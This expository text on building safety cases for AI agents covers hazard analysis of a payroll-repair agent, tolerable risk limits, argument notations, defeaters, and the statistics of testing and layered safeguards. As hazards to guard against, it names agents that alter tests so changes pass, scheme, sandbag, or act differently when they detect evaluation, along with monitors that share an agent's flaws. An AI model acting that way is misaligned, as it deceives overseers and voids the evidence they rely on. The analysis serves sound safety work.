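Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event, which can cause the harm. Feakins and colleagues explain that risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, an agent's power to change a live payroll program is a hazard, and installing a faulty change is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how likely this is to leave people unpaid, how many people it would affect, and for how long.

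One way to find hazards is to list each step of the agent's work and ask what would happen if the agent skipped it, did it badly, did it at the wrong time or did it to the wrong thing. Engineers call the formal version a hazard and operability study. The table applies this method to an agent that repairs a payroll program.

| Step | What could go wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fault report | The report contains instructions from an outsider | The agent works for the outsider |
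| Change the code | The repair breaks the calculation for part-time staff | Thousands of people receive too little |
| Test the change | The agent alters a test so that its change passes | Nobody notices the fault |
| Ask for approval | A busy reviewer approves the change without reading it | The company relies on a check that did not happen |
| Install the change | The agent installs it during the monthly pay run | Salaries arrive late |

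Each of these events can have several causes. The agent might alter the test by mistake, because an employee told it to, or because it is scheming. Barrett and colleagues assign every scenario to its main cause so they can add up the risks without counting any scenario twice. They say they have not tried this rule on scenarios with mixed causes, such as a scheming agent that manipulates a dishonest employee.

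The people who write the list will miss things. Barrett and colleagues compared theirs with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisation, and found they had not considered whether the agent might influence staff or help an outsider reach the company's data. A comparison like this takes little time and is best done before anyone builds an argument on the list.

### Two uses of one model

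Using the same model can require much more evidence for one job than for another. Car makers decide how rigorous their safety work must be from how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether anyone could control the situation. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case applied the same approach to AI. For an agent, these three factors depend largely on six features of the job.

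| Feature | Drafting internal notes | Changing production software |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reads the records of one meeting | Changes programs that customers rely on |
| Autonomy | Writes one draft when asked | Works through many steps alone |
| Reversibility | The author deletes a bad draft | Engineers can restore the old code, but may not recover lost money or data |
| Number of copies | One, working for one person | Dozens at once, all with the same weaknesses |
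| Who is exposed | A few colleagues | Customers who had no say in the decision |
| Chance to step in | A person reads the draft before using it | A fault may spread before anyone notices it |

A safety case for an agent that drafts notes may need only a page or two, with proof that the agent cannot send or change anything and a check of some drafts. A safety case for an agent that works on production software needs evidence about rare failures, how well the reviewers perform, and how quickly staff can stop the agent and undo its work.

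Two accidents that did not involve AI agents show why access and speed matter. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites both as evidence that a single change can cause severe harm under ordinary supervision, without any skill at deception. An agent that can install such changes is therefore dangerous even if tests show it is bad at scheming.

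The name of a job is a poor guide to its risk. If the note-taking agent is also given access to board papers and permission to send email, it can leak secrets to outsiders before anyone reads the draft. The short safety case then no longer covers it.

### How other industries set a tolerable risk

In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published guideline limits for the risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The document sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable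 if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A company's legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is usually what makes it do more.

Under this duty, a company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly justified. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn circular for chemical sites, reduces the duty to two questions: "What more can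 I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The circular also mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefits before they became grossly disproportionate. By that ratio, a company close to the unacceptable limit might have to spend £1 million to avoid £100,000 of harm.

The duty is useful for AI agents because it still applies after a company has met its numerical limit. If an agent has access to a database it never uses, and removing the access takes an afternoon, the company should remove it however low the estimated risk already is. British inspectors normally judge whether a company has done enough by comparing its precautions with established good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice of its own, in which case HSE expects companies to follow whatever good practice does apply and to weigh further measures one by one. In June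 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the principles of its 2001 framework.

Risk is harder to calculate for extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, and multiplying it by the probability would give no usable answer. They suggest that ALARP (reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable) eases this problem. But if the harm counts as infinite, no precaution can be grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would rule out every deployment with any such risk. Anyone making a claim about catastrophe therefore also has to decide what probability is low enough.

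### From three months to a single action

A limit such as 1 in 10,000 over three months is demanding when agents act often. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each takes 200 actions a day that could cause the harm. Over 60 working days, the agents take 50 × 200 × 60 = 600,000 such actions. The limit then allows an average risk of about 1.7 in ten billion per action (1 in 10,000 divided by 600,000).

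Dividing the limit among the actions works even if the agents' failures are related, because the chance that at least one action causes harm is never greater than the sum of the chances for each action. A company that keeps every action within its share will therefore meet the limit. If failures cluster, for example because all 50 agents have the same flaw, a higher average rate might also meet the limit, but the company would need to know how the failures cluster before relying on the higher rate.

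Barrett and colleagues allot half of their 1 in 10,000 risk to harm from malicious people, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming. With the same 600,000 actions, mistakes could then cause harm only about once in 24 billion actions.

No realistic number of tests could demonstrate such a rate directly, so the company has to change the system or the claim. It could restrict the agents' permissions until they take only 100 consequential actions in the three months, each of which could then carry a risk of 1 in a million. Or it could add a safeguard that stops 999 out of every 1,000 harmful actions. The agents would then be allowed to attempt harm in about 1.7 of every ten million consequential actions, provided that the safeguard works just as well on the rare actions that matter.

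The company cannot compare its 1 in 10,000 directly with HSE's limits for individuals, because its figure covers harm to anyone over three months. If the company renews the claim every quarter, the yearly figure is about 1 in 2,500. Suppose the harm is one death and 1,000 factory workers are equally exposed. Each worker's yearly risk is then 1 in 2.5 million, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. If only ten people work near the robots, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, and the company would have to show that it could not reasonably reduce that risk further. To make this comparison possible, the company has to state in its claim who is exposed.

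### Who is entitled to set the number

Barrett and colleagues do not derive their figure of 1 in 10,000, and they list this as an open weakness of their case. One team member, who had to show that they understood the decision, recorded that they did not understand where the number came from, even though the decision depended on it.

HSE's limit for large accidents has a stronger basis. It came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations, so an AI company cannot simply adopt it, but the company could follow the same procedure, in which elected politicians examined a particular risk in public and took responsibility for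 accepting it.

Several authors want something similar for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the tolerable risk through democratically legitimate processes and that, until they do, developers should state their own figure openly and consult the public. The paper found that no developer had explicitly set one. A developer that names no figure still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators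 what level of risk was acceptable.

How much say a company should have in setting the acceptable risk depends on who would be harmed. A company can decide alone how much of its own money to risk. It has a much weaker claim to decide how often its employees may go unpaid, and should at least consult them or their union. Where strangers could die, it should use the limit already set by law or its industry. If there is none, it should publish its own limit and the reasons for it, and consult a regulator and the people exposed.

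Whoever sets the risk limit should do so before the test results arrive, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a limit the agent already meets. In safety engineering, the "risk owner" is the person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. If the agent's risk exceeds the limit, the risk owner can pay for better safeguards, narrow the agent's job or refuse to use it, but should not be able to raise the limit alone.

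## Building the argument and looking for what would defeat it

Nobody can measure a top-level claim directly, so the writer has to break it into smaller and smaller claims until each one is specific enough for evidence to settle.

Suppose the owner of the agent that repairs a payroll program wants to claim that, over the next three months, the chance of the agent leaving more than 100 people unpaid is below 1 in 1,000. The owner can turn the list of things that could go wrong into sub-claims, such as that outsiders cannot give the agent instructions through a fault report, that the agent cannot alter the tests, and that a competent reviewer checks every change before it goes live. Evidence can support some of these directly. If the agent's account has no permission to edit the tests, a record of its permissions is good evidence that it cannot alter them. The claim about reviewers takes more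 steps, because the owner has to show that reviewers have enough time, that they can recognise a faulty change, and that the system blocks any change they have not approved. Workload records, a trial with planted faults and a test of the block could support these.

### Two notations

Long arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers usually draw them as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations for these trees are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has three basic elements, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six and began at the University of York in the early 1990s.

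| What the writer records | CAE | GSN | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to establish | Claim | Goal | The agent cannot alter the tests |
| The reasoning that links statements | Argument | Strategy | Consider each account the agent can use |
| Data or results | Evidence | Solution | The record of permissions |
| The setting | No element of its own | Context | The payroll system as configured in March |
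| Something taken as true without support | No element of its own | Assumption | Nobody lends the agent a password |
| The reason for a choice | No element of its own | Justification | The agent can reach the tests only through an account |

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses solid arrowheads to show what supports a goal and hollow ones to show its context. It forbids loops, so a goal cannot end up supporting itself. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) for its argument about cyberattacks because newcomers find it easier to read.

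Either notation will do. GSN makes assumptions harder to overlook, but a writer can still put the weakest part of the case in an assumption box and leave it unexamined. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) points out that using GSN does not make an argument true.

### Side-claims

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter way to build these trees. They objected that many steps in safety arguments are inductive, meaning the sub-claims make the claim above them likely but don't guarantee it. They want deductive steps wherever possible, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above them.

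Moving from sub-claims to the claim they support usually requires a side-claim, an extra statement that justifies the step. All the sub-claims about the payroll agent could be true and people could still go unpaid because of a hazard nobody listed. The missing side-claim is that the list covers every way the agent could leave people unpaid. Once the writer states it, a reviewer can ask for evidence, such as a record of how the owner looked for hazards and who took part.

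Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test process, which is sound if the method of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software in use. The side-claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound. With AI agents, even the third condition may fail, because a supplier can update the underlying model after the tests without telling the company that uses it.

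Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step in an argument. A writer can split a claim into parts (decomposition), make a vague claim precise (concretion), work out a value from other values (calculation), replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess (substitution), or support a claim directly with evidence (evidence incorporation). Substitution needs the closest scrutiny in AI, because developers rely on it whenever they draw conclusions about the real world from a test score. If the writer cannot yet complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding the side-claim "something missing here" with no evidence under it, so the gap stays visible.

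They also want evidence that can tell a claim apart from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true (p) with how likely it would be if the claim were false (q):

(p − q) ÷ (p + q)

A value near 1 means the evidence is strong, and a value near 0 means it hardly matters. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a disastrous mistake. If it never makes such mistakes, this result is certain, so p = 1. If it makes one in every 100 tasks on average, q is about 0.00004 and the measure is almost 1. But if it makes one in every 100,000 tasks, like the agent in the earlier example, q is about 0.99 and the measure is only about 0.005. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on these judgements and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high.

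### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim false or its support inadequate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Suppose the claim is that reviewers catch faulty changes to the payroll program, and the evidence is a trial in which they caught 19 of 20 planted faults.

| Type | What it challenges | Example |
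|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Last month reviewers approved a change that underpaid 300 people |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | Whoever ran the trial lost some of the results |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The reviewers knew about the trial and read more carefully than usual |

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out a process in which anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the tree. Until someone resolves the doubt, that part and every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim, count as unsupported. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the owner must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the problem as a small remaining risk. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the writer records why, so that later reviewers with the same worry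 can see the answer. In the payroll example, an investigator might find the email that announced the trial. The owner would then repeat the trial without warning and replace the old evidence.

People who write a safety case want it to succeed and tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour, so they have to search for defeaters deliberately. One method is to write a countercase, which argues that the top-level claim is false. Another is eliminative argumentation, in which the writer lists every reason the claim could be false and then tries to refute each one. This works only if the list is complete, which is itself a side-claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They also recommend prioritising defeaters by how much damage each would do to the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

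In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that practitioners document defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning. The paper proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, what it is, when it arose, where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. The card also states what should make the team reconsider the defeater, which is useful for agents because a model update can revive a doubt that was already settled. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

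Small doubts add up when a claim depends on every part of its argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would fall to about 70%. A full safety case may have hundreds of parts. They cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom one had a positive view of calculating confidence this way and 13 had negative views. The arithmetic is still a good reason to keep arguments short and to support important claims in more than one way. If two arguments for the same claim each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%.

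### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What a developer must assume about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | Tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, and the system will not gain one later |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The safeguards will hold |
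| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The system will behave in use as it did in tests |
| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for it | The AI adviser is honest and judges at least as well as people would |

An inability argument is the easiest to make because testers can look for the ability directly, but they still have to show that they got the best performance out of the model. They usually train it on worked examples of the dangerous task and check that it still fails. They should also try easier versions of the task, because a model that fails even those is probably a long way from being dangerous. Google DeepMind used an inability argument in its safety case on scheming. These arguments stop working as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues expected that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

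A control argument is that safeguards, such as monitoring and limited permissions, would prevent harm even if the agent could cause it and the agent or its user tried to.

A developer that makes a trustworthiness argument has to predict what an agent will do when it could cause harm. Tests may miss the rare situation in which the agent behaves badly, and its work may gradually become unlike anything in the tests. A scheming model is even harder to predict, because it would behave well throughout the tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest arranging AI systems so that several would have to misbehave at once to cause a disaster. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and two other models check its work, each missing 1 harmful act in 100. If their failures are independent, harm gets through in 1 task in 10 million. If the checkers share the agent's flaw and miss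 every harmful act it attempts, harm gets through in 1 task in 1,000. The developer therefore has to rule out every reason the models might fail together.

When people can no longer assess the work themselves, for instance because AI systems produce thousands of pages of technical research a day, they have to defer to an AI adviser's judgement of whether another system is safe. The developer then has to show that the adviser is both trustworthy and a good judge of safety. This makes a deference argument harder to support than a trustworthiness argument alone. More capable models may have better judgement, but they are not necessarily more honest.

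Most real cases will combine these arguments. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is probably safe if it cannot copy itself across the internet, or if the developer has secured the model and monitors what it does. A developer with good evidence for both conditions would still have an argument for safety if one of them failed.

### A worked example from 2024

In November 2024, AISI published the first detailed template for an inability argument, written by Goemans and colleagues. It covers cyberattacks and shows how to get from a broad claim about risk to a test score.

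| Level | Claim | Side-claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The AI cannot make a technical non-expert as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure | The chosen risk models include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | The AI performs below apprentice level on two sets of exercises | The exercises and pass marks predict performance in real attacks | Testers have an incentive to choose tasks that the AI does badly |
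| Results | The AI scored below the pass mark in each test setting | The tests drew out the AI's full ability | A hostile state may have better training data than the testers |

A risk model combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. Goemans and colleagues start with the attacks that need the least skill, reasoning that if the AI cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones. But AI abilities are often uneven, so a developer should check this on a few harder tasks.

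Nobody can safely test an AI on a real power station, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar skills. In the template these are "capture the flag" challenges, where the player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The developer has to decide what score would be worrying. Suppose non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who also have the AI solve 15%, the AI has helped them, but not enough to match the apprentices. If they solve 45%, they have beaten the apprentices' score and the claim is false. The developer also has to test the AI working alone as an agent, because a skilled attacker could build such an agent.

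This measure of help doesn't account for the number of attacks. An AI that let attackers launch 50 times as many attacks would pass if it didn't make them more skilled. Goemans and colleagues list this as a gap, along with attacks that an AI starts on its own.

These tests cannot cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the AI offline. Feakins and colleagues criticised this branch for going straight from claim to evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had already sketched a fuller argument for it in 2025, using invented details. In their sketch, the developer can take the AI offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of attack, and no such attack will cost more than $1 billion in that time.

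The side-claims make the sketch easy to criticise. The seven-day figure assumes no delay between detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the AI. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful drill, but staff may not follow the plan under real commercial pressure. In the sketch, the $1 billion limit is based on past attacks, none of which cost that much in the week after detection. An attack that relies on AI might spread faster, and the limit excludes costs incurred before detection. A developer that has published the model for download cannot take the copies offline.

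The template was written for frontier models that were too weak to give attackers much help, which is no longer true of the frontier models of 2026. OpenAI began using its Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, in August 2026. The developer of a model at that level needs one of the other kinds of argument. The template's method is still useful for weaker models, and for other dangers where the most capable models still lack the necessary capabilities.

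### Types of claim and argument

Clymer and colleagues classify arguments by the reason harm will not happen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) instead classifies the parts of a safety case by their form. It divides claims into three types. For the payroll agent, an assertion-based claim might be that the agent is safe enough for its job, a constraint-based claim that it never installs a change during the pay run, and a capability-based claim that it cannot work out how to get into the bank's systems.

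The taxonomy has five types of argument: demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. A company could defend the same agent by demonstrating its performance in tests, comparing it with the contractors who did the job before, explaining what prevents a failure, calculating the risk, or showing that it meets an accepted standard. The evidence falls into seven families, which include test results, expert opinion, formal proofs and data from real use. These types are meant to overlap, so the taxonomy is more useful for checking what a safety case lacks than for sorting its contents. A writer whose arguments are all comparative, for instance, might look for one of another type.

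Many of the jobs that agents do have no agreed right answer. For example, the paper applies its approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where experts may disagree about which bid is best. In such cases, the company can make a comparative argument that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces. But perhaps nobody ever checked how safe the old arrangement was. An agent with the same average error rate as people can also be more dangerous if it makes the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

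### Starting from hazards instead of a finished model

AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record doesn't support using safety cases for AI if researchers leave out the practices that made them useful elsewhere. Engineers in those industries first identify the hazards and remove as many as they can. They then reduce the risk from the rest, decide whether to accept what remains, and use the safety case to explain all of these decisions. Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI researchers start the safety case too late is part of this more basic objection.

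One example of the proposed approach addresses the danger that a model helps someone make chemical or biological weapons. The hazard comes partly from the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant text. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as the model flattering its users more. In the version written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the argument about each hazardous event covers development, deployment and the period after deployment.

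*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the best reply, although it does not address Feakins and colleagues directly. Engineers design a relief valve for a particular function, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. They cannot list every hazard at the design stage because some abilities appear only in tests of the finished model. The AI researchers have also acknowledged the limits of their early work. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. AISI called the cyber template a proof of concept and said that a full safety case would also cover the organisation's safety culture and staff training.

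This reply explains why tests of the finished model matter so much in AI, but it does not justify starting the safety case there. Developers choose the training data and whether to use methods that make a model's reasoning harder to read, and they can foresee some of the dangers of those choices before training begins. When tests reveal a new hazard, developers can also change how they train the model instead of only adding a safeguard at the end.

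An organisation that buys an agent cannot change its training, but it can design the agent's job. If it lists the hazards before setting the agent's permissions, it can withhold the dangerous permissions. That is usually easier than giving the agent access to the bank account and then having to argue that the agent will not misuse it.

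## Judging how much the evidence shows

The specific claims at the bottom of the argument need different kinds of evidence. For example, a test score may be good evidence that an agent can do something but poor evidence that it won't do it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | That the agent can do a task, if it succeeds | Whether it could do a task it failed, given more computing power, better tools or more effort |
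| Behavioural tests | How the agent acted in the situations tested | How it acts elsewhere, or when it doesn't think anyone is testing it |
| Red-teaming | That a particular failure is possible | Whether a better attacker would find one the testers missed |
| Study of model internals | That a model holds certain information, and that the information affects what it does | Whether researchers have found everything relevant |
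| Field data | How often people noticed harm in real use | Rare harm, unnoticed harm and harm under new conditions |
| Expert judgement | Which dangers and assumptions informed people find plausible | How often harm will happen |
| Formal proof | That a program always obeys a stated rule | Whether the rule is the right one, and whether the running system matches the proof |

In capability tests and red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make the agent cause harm, one success shows that the agent can do what they were testing for, but even a hundred failures may only show that they used poor methods. Behavioural tests put the agent in a situation where it could misbehave and record whether it does, so their results are directly relevant to an argument that the agent is trustworthy.

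Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it works. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers could tell from these numbers whether a model took its situation for a test. Altering the numbers changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. This provides evidence about causes that watching a model from outside cannot. But the method requires access to the model's inner workings, which the buyer of a closed model doesn't have. Finding no sign of a hidden aim may also just mean that the method cannot detect one.

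Formal proof can cover every case, which no number of tests can do. For example, someone could prove that the program checking permissions never lets the payroll agent edit its own tests, whatever the agent requests. The proof would not cover an employee who lends the agent a password. Proof is most useful for the simple safeguards around a model, because nobody can yet write down "leaves nobody unpaid" as a precise property of a large neural network.

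Safety case writers need expert judgement for claims that nobody can measure, such as the claim that a list of hazards is complete. Ten experts who all rely on the same article provide little more support than the article does, so a reviewer should ask for the experts' reasons as well as their conclusions.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing on every run, and no run affects another. If the failure rate is r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean runs can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for large n, an upper limit of about

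r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact limits for small trials: 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 if the plan allows for one. The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the results look good can make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

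Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would complete a test without failing. Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, examined eight published sets of test prompts. One of the most widely cited has 520 prompts and the largest has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Clean on 520 prompts | Clean on 2,100 | Clean on 10,000 | Clean on 100,000 |
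|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |

Kaur uses these figures to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Benchmarks detect common failures well but not rare ones, and before running a test, a developer can calculate which claims a result with no failures would support.

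The same arithmetic applies to field data. If the company whose 50 coding agents perform 600,000 consequential actions a quarter goes a whole quarter without harm, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful actions below 3 in 600,000, which still allows three in the next quarter. To show from its record alone that the chance of harm is less than 1 in 10,000 per quarter, the company would need 30,000 quarters without harm, or 7,500 years. A thousand similar companies pooling their records would need seven and a half years, and they would all have replaced the model by then.

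The table gives the number of clean runs the company would need to show that it meets its limit of about 1.7 in ten billion per action, and how much a safeguard or tighter permissions would reduce that number.

| Design | Harmful attempts the claim allows | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 consequential actions, no safeguard | 1.7 in ten billion | 18 billion |
| 600,000 actions, and a safeguard that stops 999 harmful attempts in 1,000 | 1.7 in ten million | 18 million |
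| 100 actions, no safeguard | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 100 actions and the same safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The company also has to show that the safeguard is that good, which means planting about 3,000 harmful attempts and having the safeguard stop all of them. With the last design, it would need about 6,000 trials in total instead of 18 billion. Each of the two results has a 5% chance of being misleading, so the company can be only about 90% confident in both together. The planted attempts also have to be as hard to catch as real ones. Even so, this is the most practical answer to the limits of testing, because restricting what an agent can do takes far less effort than running the trials that would otherwise be needed.

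### Tests that count for less than they seem

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, but they often aren't. Testers tend to write a few hundred tasks and then many variations on each, and an agent that passes one variation will probably pass the others. *Physical AI* gives the example of robot trials that share an operator or set-up.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per task and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. In that case, 30,000 runs without a failure provide as much evidence as roughly 8,800 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but it is more accurate than making no correction.

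Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this calculation. Anthropic's document on its older Claude 2 model reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the document did not give the number of harmful responses. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive. Kaur looked at nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials.

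The test tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those users were not trying to cause harm, while the test prompts imitate people who are, so the difference matters less than it seems to. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with. A company that buys an agent is in a better position because it can build tests from its own records of the work the agent will do.

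### Safeguards that fail together

If two safeguards each missed 1% of harmful actions and failed independently, only 1 in 10,000 harmful actions would get past both. But the safeguards may share a weakness. For example, two AI monitors may have been trained on the same data, or two reviewers may rely on the same incomplete log.

Engineers often estimate the effect by assuming that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures has a shared cause and defeats both at once. If each fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

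βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. This small overlap makes the two safeguards fail together about eleven times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding a third safeguard that the same cause also defeats lowers the figure only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas with three independent safeguards it would be 1 in a million. Looking for the shared cause is therefore usually better than adding another check.

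The company can measure the overlap by testing both safeguards on the same planted harmful actions and counting how many get past both. With 10,000 planted actions, it should expect one to get past both if the safeguards fail independently, and about 11 if a tenth of their failures share a cause. With 1,000, it would expect 0.1 or 1, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

Barrett and colleagues point out that people often assume their checking tools are diverse just because they tried to choose diverse ones. In their plan for the robotics company, the safety team has to gather evidence on whether the tools miss the same faults. A tool that the coding agent helped to write does not count towards diversity, because it may miss the same faults as the agent.

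### How far a clean test should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a model is safe. A safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes it 50% of the time. Of 1,000 models like this, 900 would be safe and 855 of those would pass, while 100 would be unsafe and 50 of those would pass. A pass should therefore raise the reviewer's confidence to 855 out of 905, or about 94.5%, and a failure should lower it to 45 out of 95, or about 47%.

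Passing the test adds so little confidence that a model is safe because half of unsafe models pass it too. Passing five such tests would raise that confidence to 99.6% if the results were independent. But if an unsafe model tends to pass either all five or none, five passes provide about as much evidence as one.

Whether 94.5% is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the decision-maker should be about 99% confident that the model is safe before releasing it.

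Kaur applies the same reasoning to red-teaming. One hypothetical team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a campaign fails, the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe should rise from 90% to 98.8%. A second hypothetical team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of safe ones. When its campaign fails, confidence should rise only to about 93%. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a team's record of breaking models how much more confident to be when the team fails to break one.

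A developer can estimate how often a red-team campaign succeeds against unsafe models by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Estimating the rate for safe models is harder, because somebody has to know which models are safe. A red-team report should also count campaigns rather than prompts, because an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial.

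### Drawing out what a model can do

Low scores only weakly support an inability argument if the testers did not get the model's best performance, a problem called under-elicitation. Testers may allow too little computing power, provide poor tools or write poor prompts. The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can.

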